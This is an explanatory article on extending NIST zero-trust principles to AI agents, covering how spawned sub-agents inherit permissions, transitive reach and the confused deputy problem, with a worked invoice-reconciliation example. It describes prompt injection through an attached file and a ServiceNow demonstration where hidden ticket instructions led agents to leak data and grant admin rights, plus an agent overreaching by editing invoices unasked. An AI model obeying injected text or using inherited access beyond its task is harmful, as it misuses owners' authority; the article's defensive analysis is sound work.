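# Zero Trust for AI Agents: Inherited Permissions, Spawned Sub-Agents and Time-Limited Access

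## What zero trust asks for and how agents spawn other agents

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation checks each request for access individually and doesn't trust a request because of where it comes from. It developed in response to perimeter security, the older practice of putting a firewall between a company's network and the internet and giving anyone logged in behind it access to many systems. A perimeter does little to stop an attacker who is already inside it, because the attacker can move from one compromised machine to the next. Security engineers call this lateral movement.

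Before the term "zero trust" existed, the US Department of Defense had worked on a design called "black core", which protected individual transactions instead of the edge of the network. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, argued publicly against relying on network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, became the reference text for the approach. NIST then worked with 24 collaborators on a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

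Companies now want to apply zero trust to AI agents, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent can start other agents, pass permissions to them and keep working for hours, sometimes in another company's systems. How well zero trust works for such agents depends a good deal on what the 2020 text requires, and in places it requires less than its reputation suggests.

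### The definition and the seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. Least privilege means that whoever makes the request gets only the rights that the action needs, for instance to read a record but not to delete it. Per-request means that each request gets its own decision, and the authors warn against treating all later requests as equally valid once somebody has logged in. An organisation that regards its own network as compromised plans as if an attacker were already inside, so it trusts a request from the next office no more than one from a hotel. Rose and colleagues aim to reduce uncertainty and do not think anyone can eliminate it.

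Every such decision involves authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, and authorization, which determines whether that party may carry out the operation. NIST calls this party the "subject" and includes applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so the definition already covers AI agents.

Seven tenets spell the definition out. In brief:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
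2. The organisation secures all communication regardless of network location, including traffic inside its own network.
3. Subjects get access to each resource one session at a time, after an evaluation of trust and with the least privileges that the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It draws on the observable state of the subject, the application and the device, and possibly on behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day or reports of an attack in progress.
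5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all the devices and software that it owns or works with.
6. Authentication and authorization are dynamic, the organisation enforces them strictly before it allows access, and it keeps re-evaluating trust while communication goes on.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and communications, and uses it to improve its policies.

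The authors present these as an ideal and concede that an organisation may not manage all of them in pure form.

Discussions of agents usually reduce zero trust to minimum scope, no standing access and contextual evaluation. Minimum scope appears almost word for word in tenet 3. Contextual evaluation, which means judging a request by the circumstances in which it arrives, is based on tenets 4 and 6. No standing access is harder to find in the seven tenets, none of which uses the phrase. Standing access is access that stays available even when no current task needs it, such as an administrator's account that works all night although nobody is on shift. The phrase "no standing access" comes from privileged-access management, the practice of controlling powerful accounts, in which engineers grant elevated rights for one job and withdraw them afterwards. NIST has since adopted similar wording.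 Fisher (2026) notes in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents published in August, that just-in-time access and "least standing privilege" are still not in operation everywhere, even though zero trust has become common.

Tenet 3 instead grants access by the session, which is a looser rule. Rose and colleagues want the organisation to evaluate trust before it grants access, but they allow the evaluation to have taken place "sometime recently" rather than directly before the session or transaction, and they do not define "recently". They do set one firm limit, that authorization for one resource must not automatically give access to another. Tenet 6 allows for more frequent checks, with fresh authentication and authorization after a set time, when a subject requests a new resource or modifies one, or when its activity looks anomalous. The organisation still chooses in its own policy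 which of these events trigger a new check, balancing security against usability and cost.

The definition and tenet 3 also differ, because the definition refers to decisions per request and tenet 3 to access per session. The difference hardly matters for an employee who opens a database, looks up a few records and closes it. It matters more for software that sends thousands of requests in a single session, because an organisation could check the software once, at the start, and still claim with some justification that it had followed tenet 3.

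### Where the decision happens

In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether a request may go ahead, and a separate policy enforcement point, which sits between the subject and the resource, lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

The subject sends a request to the enforcement point, which forwards it to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. If the engine approves, the administrator generates any credential the session requires and configures the enforcement point to open a connection. If the engine refuses, or later reverses an approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to shut the connection down. All these instructions travel on a control plane, a channel logically separate from the data plane that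 carries the organisation's work. This arrangement works only if nobody can reach the resource except through an enforcement point.

The paper calls the area beyond the enforcement point the implicit trust zone, where everyone is trusted to the level set by the last check. It gives the example of an airport, where passengers who have passed through security wait near the gates with crew and airport employees, and all of them are treated as trusted. The checkpoint has no control over what happens beyond it. Designers therefore try to keep the zone as small as possible by moving the check closer to the resource, as an airport would if it posted a guard at every gate.

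The policy engine makes its decisions with what NIST calls a trust algorithm. The inputs are the request, a database of subjects with their attributes and privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the resource owners' requirements, and reports about current threats. Some algorithms grant access only if the request meets every condition. Others compute a score from weighted inputs and compare it with a threshold, so they can reduce access instead of refusing it, for example by letting a subject read a file but not change it.

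The distinction between singular and contextual trust algorithms matters more for agents. A singular algorithm evaluates each request without considering the subject's history. This is fast, but an attacker who stays within the stolen account's normal role can escape notice. A contextual algorithm also considers the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. If the account suddenly requests more than 100, a singular algorithm may allow them all because each request may be permissible on its own, while a contextual one may send an alert. In another example, an accountant who usually works in business hours has an account that tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location. A contextual algorithm may then require stronger proof of identity. Rose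 and colleagues consider contextual algorithms preferable, but note that an organisation's infrastructure will not always support them.

### Agents, sub-agents and the tokens they carry

NIST, announcing its work on AI agents, described them as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously, a definition that would also cover much ordinary automation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), gives a more useful account of how agents work. It describes an agentic system as one that receives instructions, gathers further information from other resources based on those instructions, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this loop many times. Each time, the language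 model receives the result of the previous tool call and selects the next step.

Starting another agent can be one of those steps. The model writes a description of part of the work, and the program around the model launches a second agent with that description, a set of tools and a way to access the data it will need. The new agent is a sub-agent, and the agent that started it is its parent. A sub-agent may start sub-agents of its own. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task and starts the first sub-agents.

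Dividing work among agents can improve security as well as speed. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* covers an October 2026 conference in Washington where Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet recommended splitting tasks among agents and giving each only the privileges it needs for its specific actions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said there that agents should not automatically inherit the access rights of the employees who use them. The benefit Fernandez describes depends on Rojas's condition, because if every new agent receives all of its parent's privileges, splitting the work only increases the number of programs an attacker could subvert.

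A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource. Engineers often write it as a pair, such as invoices:read for reading invoices. In practice, a program gets access by presenting an access token, a credential that a service accepts as proof of certain permissions until the token expires. The token's scope is the set of permissions it carries. OAuth 2.0, an authorization standard, provides the usual rules for issuing and delivering these tokens. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main method of authorization.

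Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST points out that a bearer token carries no cryptographic proof that the presenter is its rightful holder, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An enforcement point can check what an ordinary bearer token permits, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether the orchestrator, a sub-agent or a thief sent it.

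### An overnight reconciliation

An example can show where these mechanisms work and where they fail. An analyst in a company's finance department holds five permissions: invoices:read, invoices:write, suppliers:read, payments:execute and payroll:read. Before going home for the day, she asks an agent to reconcile the month's invoices with the company's supplier records. The run takes nine hours.

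The agent that receives the analyst's task is the orchestrator. The company allows it to hold at most invoices:read, invoices:write, suppliers:read, payments:execute and mail:send. This ceiling only partly overlaps with the analyst's own five permissions, which include reading the payroll but not sending mail.

The orchestrator starts two sub-agents, a reader for the invoices and a checker for supplier records held by a logistics partner. The checker finds a record with an attached file and starts a parser to extract the contents of that one file.

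| Party | Started by | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Analyst | Plans and completes the reconciliation |
| Reader | Orchestrator | Reads the invoices |
| Checker | Orchestrator | Compares supplier records at the logistics partner |
| Parser | Checker | Extracts the contents of one attached file |

Delegation means giving another party authority to act on one's behalf while both remain identifiable. The analyst delegates to the orchestrator, the orchestrator to the checker, and the checker to the parser, forming a delegation chain. This chain crosses trust domains because the logistics partner runs its own. A trust domain is the set of systems governed by one authority that issues credentials and sets policy. The partner doesn't know of the analyst, and nobody at either company decided in advance to create the parser.

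The parser has the smallest job of the four and probably the most dangerous one. It reads a file written by someone outside the company, which can contain text that the language model treats as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Fernandez called this a realistic threat because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input. The harm a malicious file can do depends on the parser's permissions. A parser that can only read that file can return false data, but one with payments:execute in its scope could also send money. Security researchers call a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy.

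### Which assumptions of 2020 agents strain

Suppose the company checks the orchestrator thoroughly when the run begins and never again. In the airport analogy, all four agents then spend the night in the boarding area. The 2020 text's remedy is to put enforcement points in front of the invoices, the supplier records and the payment system, and to evaluate requests there. But that evaluation relies on some assumptions about subjects, sessions and requests that fit employees better than agents.

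One expectation of zero trust is a stable subject. The trust algorithm looks up the subject in a database, and a contextual algorithm compares its behavior with its past behavior. The parser has no past behavior to compare, because it is created for one file and may be gone a few minutes later. The company could attribute the parser's requests to the analyst instead, but her usual pattern comes from working at a desk during the day. An account that suddenly works through the night and reads invoices faster than any person could would resemble the suspicious accountant in NIST's example. Either the alarm would sound every night, or an administrator would raise the threshold so far that the system would miss a real theft. Booth and colleagues ask, without answering, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only as long as its task.

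The problem is worse if the analyst gives the orchestrator her own password, which NIST describes as common. The log then attributes every action to her. NIST says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it, so that an investigator can distinguish the agent from its operator and still connect them.

Session length is another difficulty, because agents' sessions can be unusually long or short. The orchestrator runs for nine hours, which is a long time to rely on a check that took place "sometime recently". Credentials that an administrator issues by hand, or that last a day by default, don't suit the parser, which runs for only a few minutes. NIST notes that short-lived agents are already common, but that not everyone who deploys them realises that their credentials should be equally short-lived. Reauthentication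 is also easier when a person is at the keyboard and can confirm a login on her phone. Here the analyst is asleep, and if the agents woke her for every decision, she would soon approve whatever appeared on the screen. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals flood a user with login prompts until she accepts one.

The third assumption is that the organisation can roughly foresee what a subject will request. Rose and colleagues want the organisation to base access policies on the roles and needs of its mission, and they expect administrators to spend an initial period tuning those policies to correct wrong refusals. That works for a job with a settled routine. An agent, in NIST's description, can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals", and may use tools or data that nobody intended it to touch. The orchestrator might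 find that it cannot settle a disputed invoice without the supplier's contract, which nobody thought to include in its permissions. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

NIST treats most of the trouble with agents as old identity management problems in a new setting, and maintains that existing standards can already supply tightly scoped tokens that are valid only for a particular recipient. The 2020 text counts applications as subjects from its first pages. Companies have also run overnight batch jobs for decades, and cloud platforms start and stop short-lived processes all the time. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* claims that enterprise identity systems assume human users and that agents violate this assumption. That may be a fair description of many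 installed systems, but it does not fit the 2020 text.

This reply is weakest on unpredictability. In a conventional system, a programmer specifies which service calls which, so an administrator can derive the permissions from the code. With agents, the model selects which services to call during the run. A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The same is true of employees, but an employee with too much access usually works at human speed and knows that she can be held to account.

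### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a final guideline on how zero trust applies to agents. From 5 February to 2 April 2026, it took comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. One question in the paper is how zero-trust principles can apply to agent authorization. Others concern policies that change when an agent gains access to new tools, authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and ways of tying an agent's actions back to a human approval. Booth and colleagues list Special Publication 800-207 among the guidelines they intend to apply, along with OAuth and several standards for identifying software.

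Over 600 formal replies came in, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a conference session on the project. Some came from companies that sell identity products and have an interest in the outcome. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID offers its experience with identity wallets and digital credentials as a basis for agents. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, set out the view of the password-management company 1Password that agent identity is a set of problems rather than one, including how to identify, enrol and authenticate agents. That is hard to dispute, since the concept paper sorts its questions under similar headings.

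NIST drew on the comments for its August post, in which it warned against shared passwords, long-lived tokens and broad access. In that post, it referred readers to a draft on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and on 15 September it finalised guidelines on the subject (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), followed on 27 October.

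According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these ten tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Temporary access goes further than the 2020 tenets, which called for access by session but set no limit on how long a session lasts. According to the same article, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets.

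A presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's page is now titled NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so readers who search for the original name may miss it. In November 2026 the page listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the replies to the concept paper and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations and finally publish a practice guide with example implementations built from commercially available products.

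The first phase covers agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources for now. The reader and the orchestrator clearly fall within those limits. The checker is a borderline case because it is another company's software from the logistics partner's point of view. Whether it counts as untrusted depends on arrangements between the two companies that the concept paper does not describe.

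## How a spawned agent comes to hold its parent's permissions

A sub-agent needs access to some data to be useful, so the program that starts it has to supply that access. The program could request a new credential for each sub-agent, limited to its task, but developers often reuse the parent's credentials because they already work and requesting new ones takes extra effort. In the overnight reconciliation, this gives the parser access to far more than the one file it has to read.

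### Routes from parent to child

The simplest way for a sub-agent to get its parent's permissions is through a shared key. Developers commonly keep the key to a service in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system makes available to a running program. When that program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of its variables. If the company put its payment key in the orchestrator's environment and each sub-agent runs as a new process on the same machine, every sub-agent can read the key, even though nobody decided to share it.

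A developer can also forward the user's token. The orchestrator received the analyst's access token when she logged in, and it attaches that token to its sub-agents' requests. Services then treat each request as hers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling access in agent systems, calls this kind of arrangement full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints. Its alternatives include delegation with a limited scope and delegation that can pass through only a fixed number of agents. Forwarding the token amounts to full delegation whatever the developer intended, because an ordinary bearer token permits the same operations whichever agent presents it.

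A sub-agent can gain its parent's permissions without receiving a credential. Agent frameworks give the model a list of the tools it can call, and the program that starts a sub-agent can give it the parent's list. The software behind each tool keeps the credential and uses it for whichever agent makes the call, so a company that traces only where its tokens go would miss the sub-agent's access.

Several agents may also share a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The account needs every permission that any of those agents needs, so even the agent with the smallest job gets all of them. Sharing the account also hides who made each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which an orchestrator summarises the user's task and a sub-agent gets only part of the description. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential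 that identifies the software running the agents but not the user. The service can authenticate the request and still be unable to connect it to anything the user authorised. The paper calls this the transitive delegation problem. Suppose the analyst wrote that nobody should pay anything until she is back. If the orchestrator leaves that sentence out when it briefs a sub-agent, neither the sub-agent's instructions nor the service account's permissions will include the limit.

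Finally, an agent that lacks a permission may be able to instruct an agent that has it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the second agent accepts such a request as a legitimate instruction. According to the paper, language models are prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt, but the same trick works on many processes that involve no AI. The agents don't exchange credentials, so giving the parser a very narrow token doesn't help if the parser can get the orchestrator to make a payment.

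### What current products pass on by default

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer defines a sub-agent in a short text file that requires only a name and a description. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that if the file doesn't list any tools, the sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools, except those removed by two filters. One filter removes a few functions that mostly concern the conversation itself, such as asking the user a question. The other shortens the list of built-in tools for sub-agents that run in the background, which most do by default. Background sub-agents still keep the tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages, as well as every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol. A company would probably connect its invoice and payment systems through that protocol, so the filters would leave the most sensitive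 tools in place.

A Claude Code session also has a permission mode, which determines how often the software asks the user before acting. A sub-agent inherits this mode unless its file sets another one. But Claude Code ignores that setting when the main conversation is in one of three modes that approve some or all actions without asking, so a developer can't rely on the file to keep a sub-agent in a more cautious mode. Claude Code is stricter about settings that would make a sub-agent more permissive than the main conversation. A sub-agent can't skip permission prompts unless the main conversation does, and if the main conversation is in a read-only planning mode, its sub-agents normally stay in that mode too.

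Permissions can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a background sub-agent needs approval, the user sees a prompt and can grant the request for the rest of the session, including the main conversation. A sub-agent may also share its parent's live connection to an outside server. This happens when the sub-agent's file refers by name to a server the developer has already set up, and the server may be unable to distinguish the sub-agent from its parent.

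According to Anthropic, when developers build an agent with its toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, the model can start a built-in general-purpose sub-agent even if they haven't defined any sub-agents, unless they switch that option off. This sub-agent gets every tool that sub-agents can have.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly gives a sub-agent its parent's sandbox policy, the rules that restrict which files and network connections a program can use. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a developer can write a file that sets a different policy for a sub-agent, but anything the file omits, including the list of connected servers, comes from the parent session. If the user loosens permissions during the session, or switches off approvals and the sandbox with the "--yolo" option, Codex applies that choice to each new sub-agent, even if the sub-agent's file sets a stricter policy.

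Codex sub-agents have fewer permissions to inherit, though. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that, by default, the agent has no network access and can typically touch only the files in the current workspace. Codex also allows only one layer of sub-agents unless the user raises the limit, so the orchestrator could start the checker, but the checker couldn't start the parser. Claude Code allows three layers, which is enough for the whole reconciliation.

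OpenAI's documentation says that Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them, but this may be out of date. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a newer "proactive" setting that lets Codex start them without being asked, with every child still inheriting the parent's sandbox policy.

Both companies advise developers to restrict sub-agents, and both supply read-only examples. However, developers have to add the restriction themselves, and a developer who writes the shortest file that works will leave it out.

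OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, gives worse results. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model a network of agents in which every agent has a role and every role has a set of authorised resources. They then state a condition that a secure framework should meet:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is a sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role and τ gives the resources authorised for that role, so the sub-agent may use only those resources. Cai and colleagues tested a standard OpenClaw installation and report that it broke this condition. They also found that sub-agents inherited their parent's memory without restriction, that they kept working from stale memory after the parent's had changed, and that one sub-agent could terminate another it had not started. The same failures appeared with models from five other vendors, which is good evidence that the fault lies in the framework rather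 than in a particular model.

The condition limits a sub-agent's permissions by its role but not by its parent's permissions, so a parent with few permissions could start a sub-agent whose role has many. The parent could then use those permissions indirectly.

### The parser and the payment system

The parser needs only one permission, file:read, to read the attached file. If the company relies on inheritance all the way down the chain, the parser's permissions depend instead on the route.

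| Route | What the parser can use | Can it cause a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's key in an environment variable | The orchestrator's five permissions | Yes |
| Analyst's token, forwarded | The analyst's five permissions, including payroll:read | Yes |
| Orchestrator's tool list, copied | Tools covering the orchestrator's five permissions | Yes |
| Common service account | At least the orchestrator's five permissions, plus those of any other software on the account | Yes |
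| Indirect use | Only file:read, plus whatever other agents do at its request | Yes, if the orchestrator complies |

The payment permission is in every row because both the analyst and the orchestrator hold it. The other permissions determine what else could go wrong. With the analyst's token, the parser could read salaries but not send mail. It could email supplier data to an outsider if it had the orchestrator's permissions, but it couldn't open the payroll. With a service account that covered both sets of permissions, a malicious file could make the parser read the salaries and send them out in one run.

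Rose and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants money may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's account. Inheritance gives all four agents this access, including the one that reads a stranger's file.

### Reach through other agents

Indirect use makes it necessary to count more than what an agent holds. Let P(a) be the set of permissions that agent a holds itself. Its transitive reach consists of those permissions together with the reach of every agent it can instruct:

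Reach(a) = P(a) ∪ Reach(b₁) ∪ Reach(b₂) ∪ …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are all the agents that a can instruct. If two agents can instruct each other, the definition refers back to itself. The way to calculate it is then to start at a, follow every line of instruction until no new agent turns up, and collect the permissions of all the agents found on the way.

Suppose the company gives each sub-agent only the permissions it needs. The parser holds file:read, the checker holds suppliers:read and the reader holds invoices:read, while the orchestrator keeps its five permissions. If instructions pass only from parent to child, the parser can reach only file:read. The checker can reach suppliers:read directly and file:read by instructing the parser. The orchestrator can reach every permission.

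Now suppose that the parser can send the orchestrator a message that the orchestrator will act on. The parser and the checker still hold the same permissions as before, but the parser's reach grows from one permission to six, its own and the orchestrator's five. The checker's reach grows to the same six because it can instruct the parser.

It is not always clear whether a sub-agent can instruct its parent. Officially it only returns a result, but a result can carry injected instructions, just as a file can. Anthropic describes a scan that flags a report if it imitates Claude Code's own system messages or mentions certain permission settings, and a header telling the model that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, and Anthropic tells developers not to use it as a substitute for restricting what sub-agents can reach.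 For a security review, it seems prudent to include the line from child to parent and treat the calculated reach as the worst case.

An administrator who reviews the four agents' permissions one at a time will find nothing wrong with the parser. Which agents can instruct which others is configured elsewhere, for instance in messaging settings or in the tool that starts sub-agents, and some of the agents don't exist yet at the time of the review. Anthropic's documentation, for example, advises developers not to give the tool for starting sub-agents to a code reviewer that should remain read-only. The tool looks harmless on a list of the reviewer's own tools, but Anthropic presumably advises this because the reviewer could use it to start a sub-agent that can write.

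*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) likewise defines an agent's reach as everything its tools can bring about, directly or indirectly. For the paper, a commercial coding agent listed and classified its tools in a single session, and six of them could start another agent. The agent relied on the tools' descriptions, so the count is a rough estimate for one product. The paper also concludes that if a new agent receives the same tools as its parent, blocking the tool that starts agents doesn't reduce the parent's reach.

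One remedy is to narrow permissions along a chain of calls. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) limits a chain to the tools that appear in every participating agent's tool set. If the parser asked the orchestrator for a payment, the system would refuse because payments:execute is in the orchestrator's set but not the parser's.

An intersection rule would prevent some of what developers use sub-agents for. Claude Code, for example, lets a developer connect an outside server to one sub-agent only, so that descriptions of the server's tools don't take up space in the main conversation. The parent then benefits from tools it doesn't have, which the rule wouldn't allow.

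A company could instead review all its agents together. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose describing an application's agents, tools, data sources and human approval points as one graph, with limits on how the graph may change while the application runs. An administrator could use this description to work out what each agent can access, provided the running system stays within it.

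### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem got its name in 1988 from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could save them.

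That directory also held the company's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the file.

Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in its own directory, because some users had legitimate access to them, and checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The problem, in his account, was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which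 combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. He also noticed that the code was correct when first written and became wrong only later, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission, so a review of the code alone would have found nothing.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The definition doesn't require bad intentions. It fits two situations in the reconciliation. If the parser has inherited payments:execute, the parser is the deputy and whoever wrote the malicious file is the user. If the parser has only file:read but can persuade the orchestrator to pay, the orchestrator is the deputy.

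Whether an agent is a confused deputy depends on who counts as the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between the agent's rights and those of the authenticated person who started the task. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent, which has access, runs the query. A system could catch that case by checking the employee's permissions first. The same check would let a malicious invoice through, because the authenticated person there is the analyst, who is entitled to make payments.

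Rose and colleagues raised the problem in 2020, in a short passage on using artificial intelligence and other software agents to administer a zero-trust system. They call such software a non-person entity (NPE) and warn that an attacker may "induce or coerce an NPE to perform some task" that the attacker lacks the privileges to perform. They add that an agent may face weaker authentication requirements than a human administrator, such as a single key instead of several proofs of identity. The passage concerns agents that manage the security system itself, but the reasoning applies with little change to agents that do other work, such as reconciling invoices. Rose and colleagues offer no specific defence against such deception, and they consider mistaken decisions by the software, such as missed attacks and false alarms, the bigger risk.

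### One agent recruiting another at ServiceNow

In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, demonstrated the problem in Now Assist. This is the AI system of ServiceNow, whose platform many organisations use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Agents in Now Assist can find one another and share work even if nobody has put them in a common workflow. Agents that an administrator deploys to the same channel automatically join the same team, and the software marks them as discoverable by default. Costello observed that users often don't realise this.

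Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a low-privileged account that could file tickets but not read other users' tickets, and used it to file a ticket with hidden instructions for any agent that processed it. When the administrator had the first agent work on this ticket, that agent brought in the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket to a place where the low-privileged user could read them. In other tests, he got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

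In this case, the agents inherited the administrator's right to read and change records. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. The author of the text that misled the agents had none of those privileges. Because the user was the administrator, checking the user's rights would not have helped.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it follows from default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". The attack worked only where agents could use their tools without supervision. He recommended requiring human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

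The demonstration is limited evidence. Costello built the test environment himself and doesn't report that any criminal has used the method, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour. Still, the agents were standard and the vendor didn't dispute the result, so the finding about the defaults seems solid.

### Attacks, overreach and misconfiguration

Security papers on agents tend to start from an attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for example, lists threats in which injected text turns an agent against its owner within the agent's existing authority, injected text leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task, or a compromised sub-agent's excessive permissions let the damage spread beyond its own job. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that agents never exceed their privileges unless hostile input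 prompts them to. That assumption is reasonable for a study of attacks, but incidents that AI laboratories reported in 2026 make it hard to accept for agents in general.

An agent can overreach with no attacker involved. Suppose the parser finds that an amount in the attached file differs from the one on the invoice. Its task is to report the figure, but if it has inherited invoices:write, it may correct the invoice, which looks helpful. Scanning the file for malicious instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the file doesn't contain any.

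Misconfiguration can cause harm without an attacker or a misjudgement by the model. For example, an administrator might connect a supposed test run to the live payment system, and the orchestrator would then send real money by following its instructions exactly. Rechecking the configuration might prevent this, but better training of the model would not.

These causes often occur together. In the ServiceNow demonstration, an attacker supplied the instructions, but default settings connected the agents and gave them an administrator's privileges. A filter for injected text addresses only the attacker, while putting agents in separate teams reduces what either a misled or an overeager agent can do. Whatever the cause, an agent's transitive reach limits what it can do through the system's permissions, so a company has reason to reduce that reach even when it can't predict what will go wrong.

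### Why developers keep inheritance

Inheritance persists partly because it is simple. A developer configures one set of permissions, and every sub-agent works without further setup. With separate permissions, someone has to decide what each sub-agent needs, including those the model creates during the run.

Inheriting the parent's permissions also prevents failures. According to OpenAI, when Codex runs without a person present and a sub-agent attempts something that requires fresh approval, the action fails and the parent receives an error. During the overnight reconciliation the analyst is asleep, so a missing permission could hold up the work until morning.

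Sub-agents can also need the parent's context. Claude Code offers a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with the parent's entire conversation and exactly the same tools. This suits tasks that would take too much explaining to a fresh sub-agent. A fork is also cheaper, because its instructions and tool definitions match the parent's and the software can reuse text the model has already processed. A fork with a shorter tool list would presumably lose some of the saving. But a fork also receives anything harmful in the conversation. Cai and colleagues warn that inherited memory can carry an attacker's instructions from a compromised parent into each new sub-agent.

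The best security argument for inheritance is that restrictions pass down along with permissions. If a Claude Code user forbids a command in the settings or configures checks to run before each tool call, those restrictions also apply to sub-agents. Otherwise, a parent could escape its own limits by starting a sub-agent that didn't have them. This is a reason to cap a sub-agent's permissions at its parent's, but not to grant every sub-agent all of them.

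Whether the convenience of full inheritance justifies the risk depends on what permissions the parent holds. A Codex sub-agent that inherits its parent's default policy can damage files in one workspace but has no network connection, so full inheritance adds little risk. In the reconciliation, full inheritance gives the parser access to the company's money, which it doesn't need because it only opens one file. The checker is a harder case because it may need a record that nobody foresaw, and without inherited access it would have to stop there.

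## Passing on less than one holds: token exchange and capability tokens

To avoid full inheritance, a company needs a rule for how much authority each sub-agent gets, and credentials that enforce it. An authorization server, which issues the company's access tokens, can issue a narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. Alternatively, an agent can add limits to the token it already has and pass on the result without contacting a server.

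### Delegation and the intersection rule

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues; internet standard RFC 8693) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some context, and nobody in that context can tell the two apart. If B delegates to A, both remain identifiable. The server can restrict an impersonation token in scope or time, but the invoice service would still record the analyst as the author of every request, as it does when a developer forwards the analyst's token.

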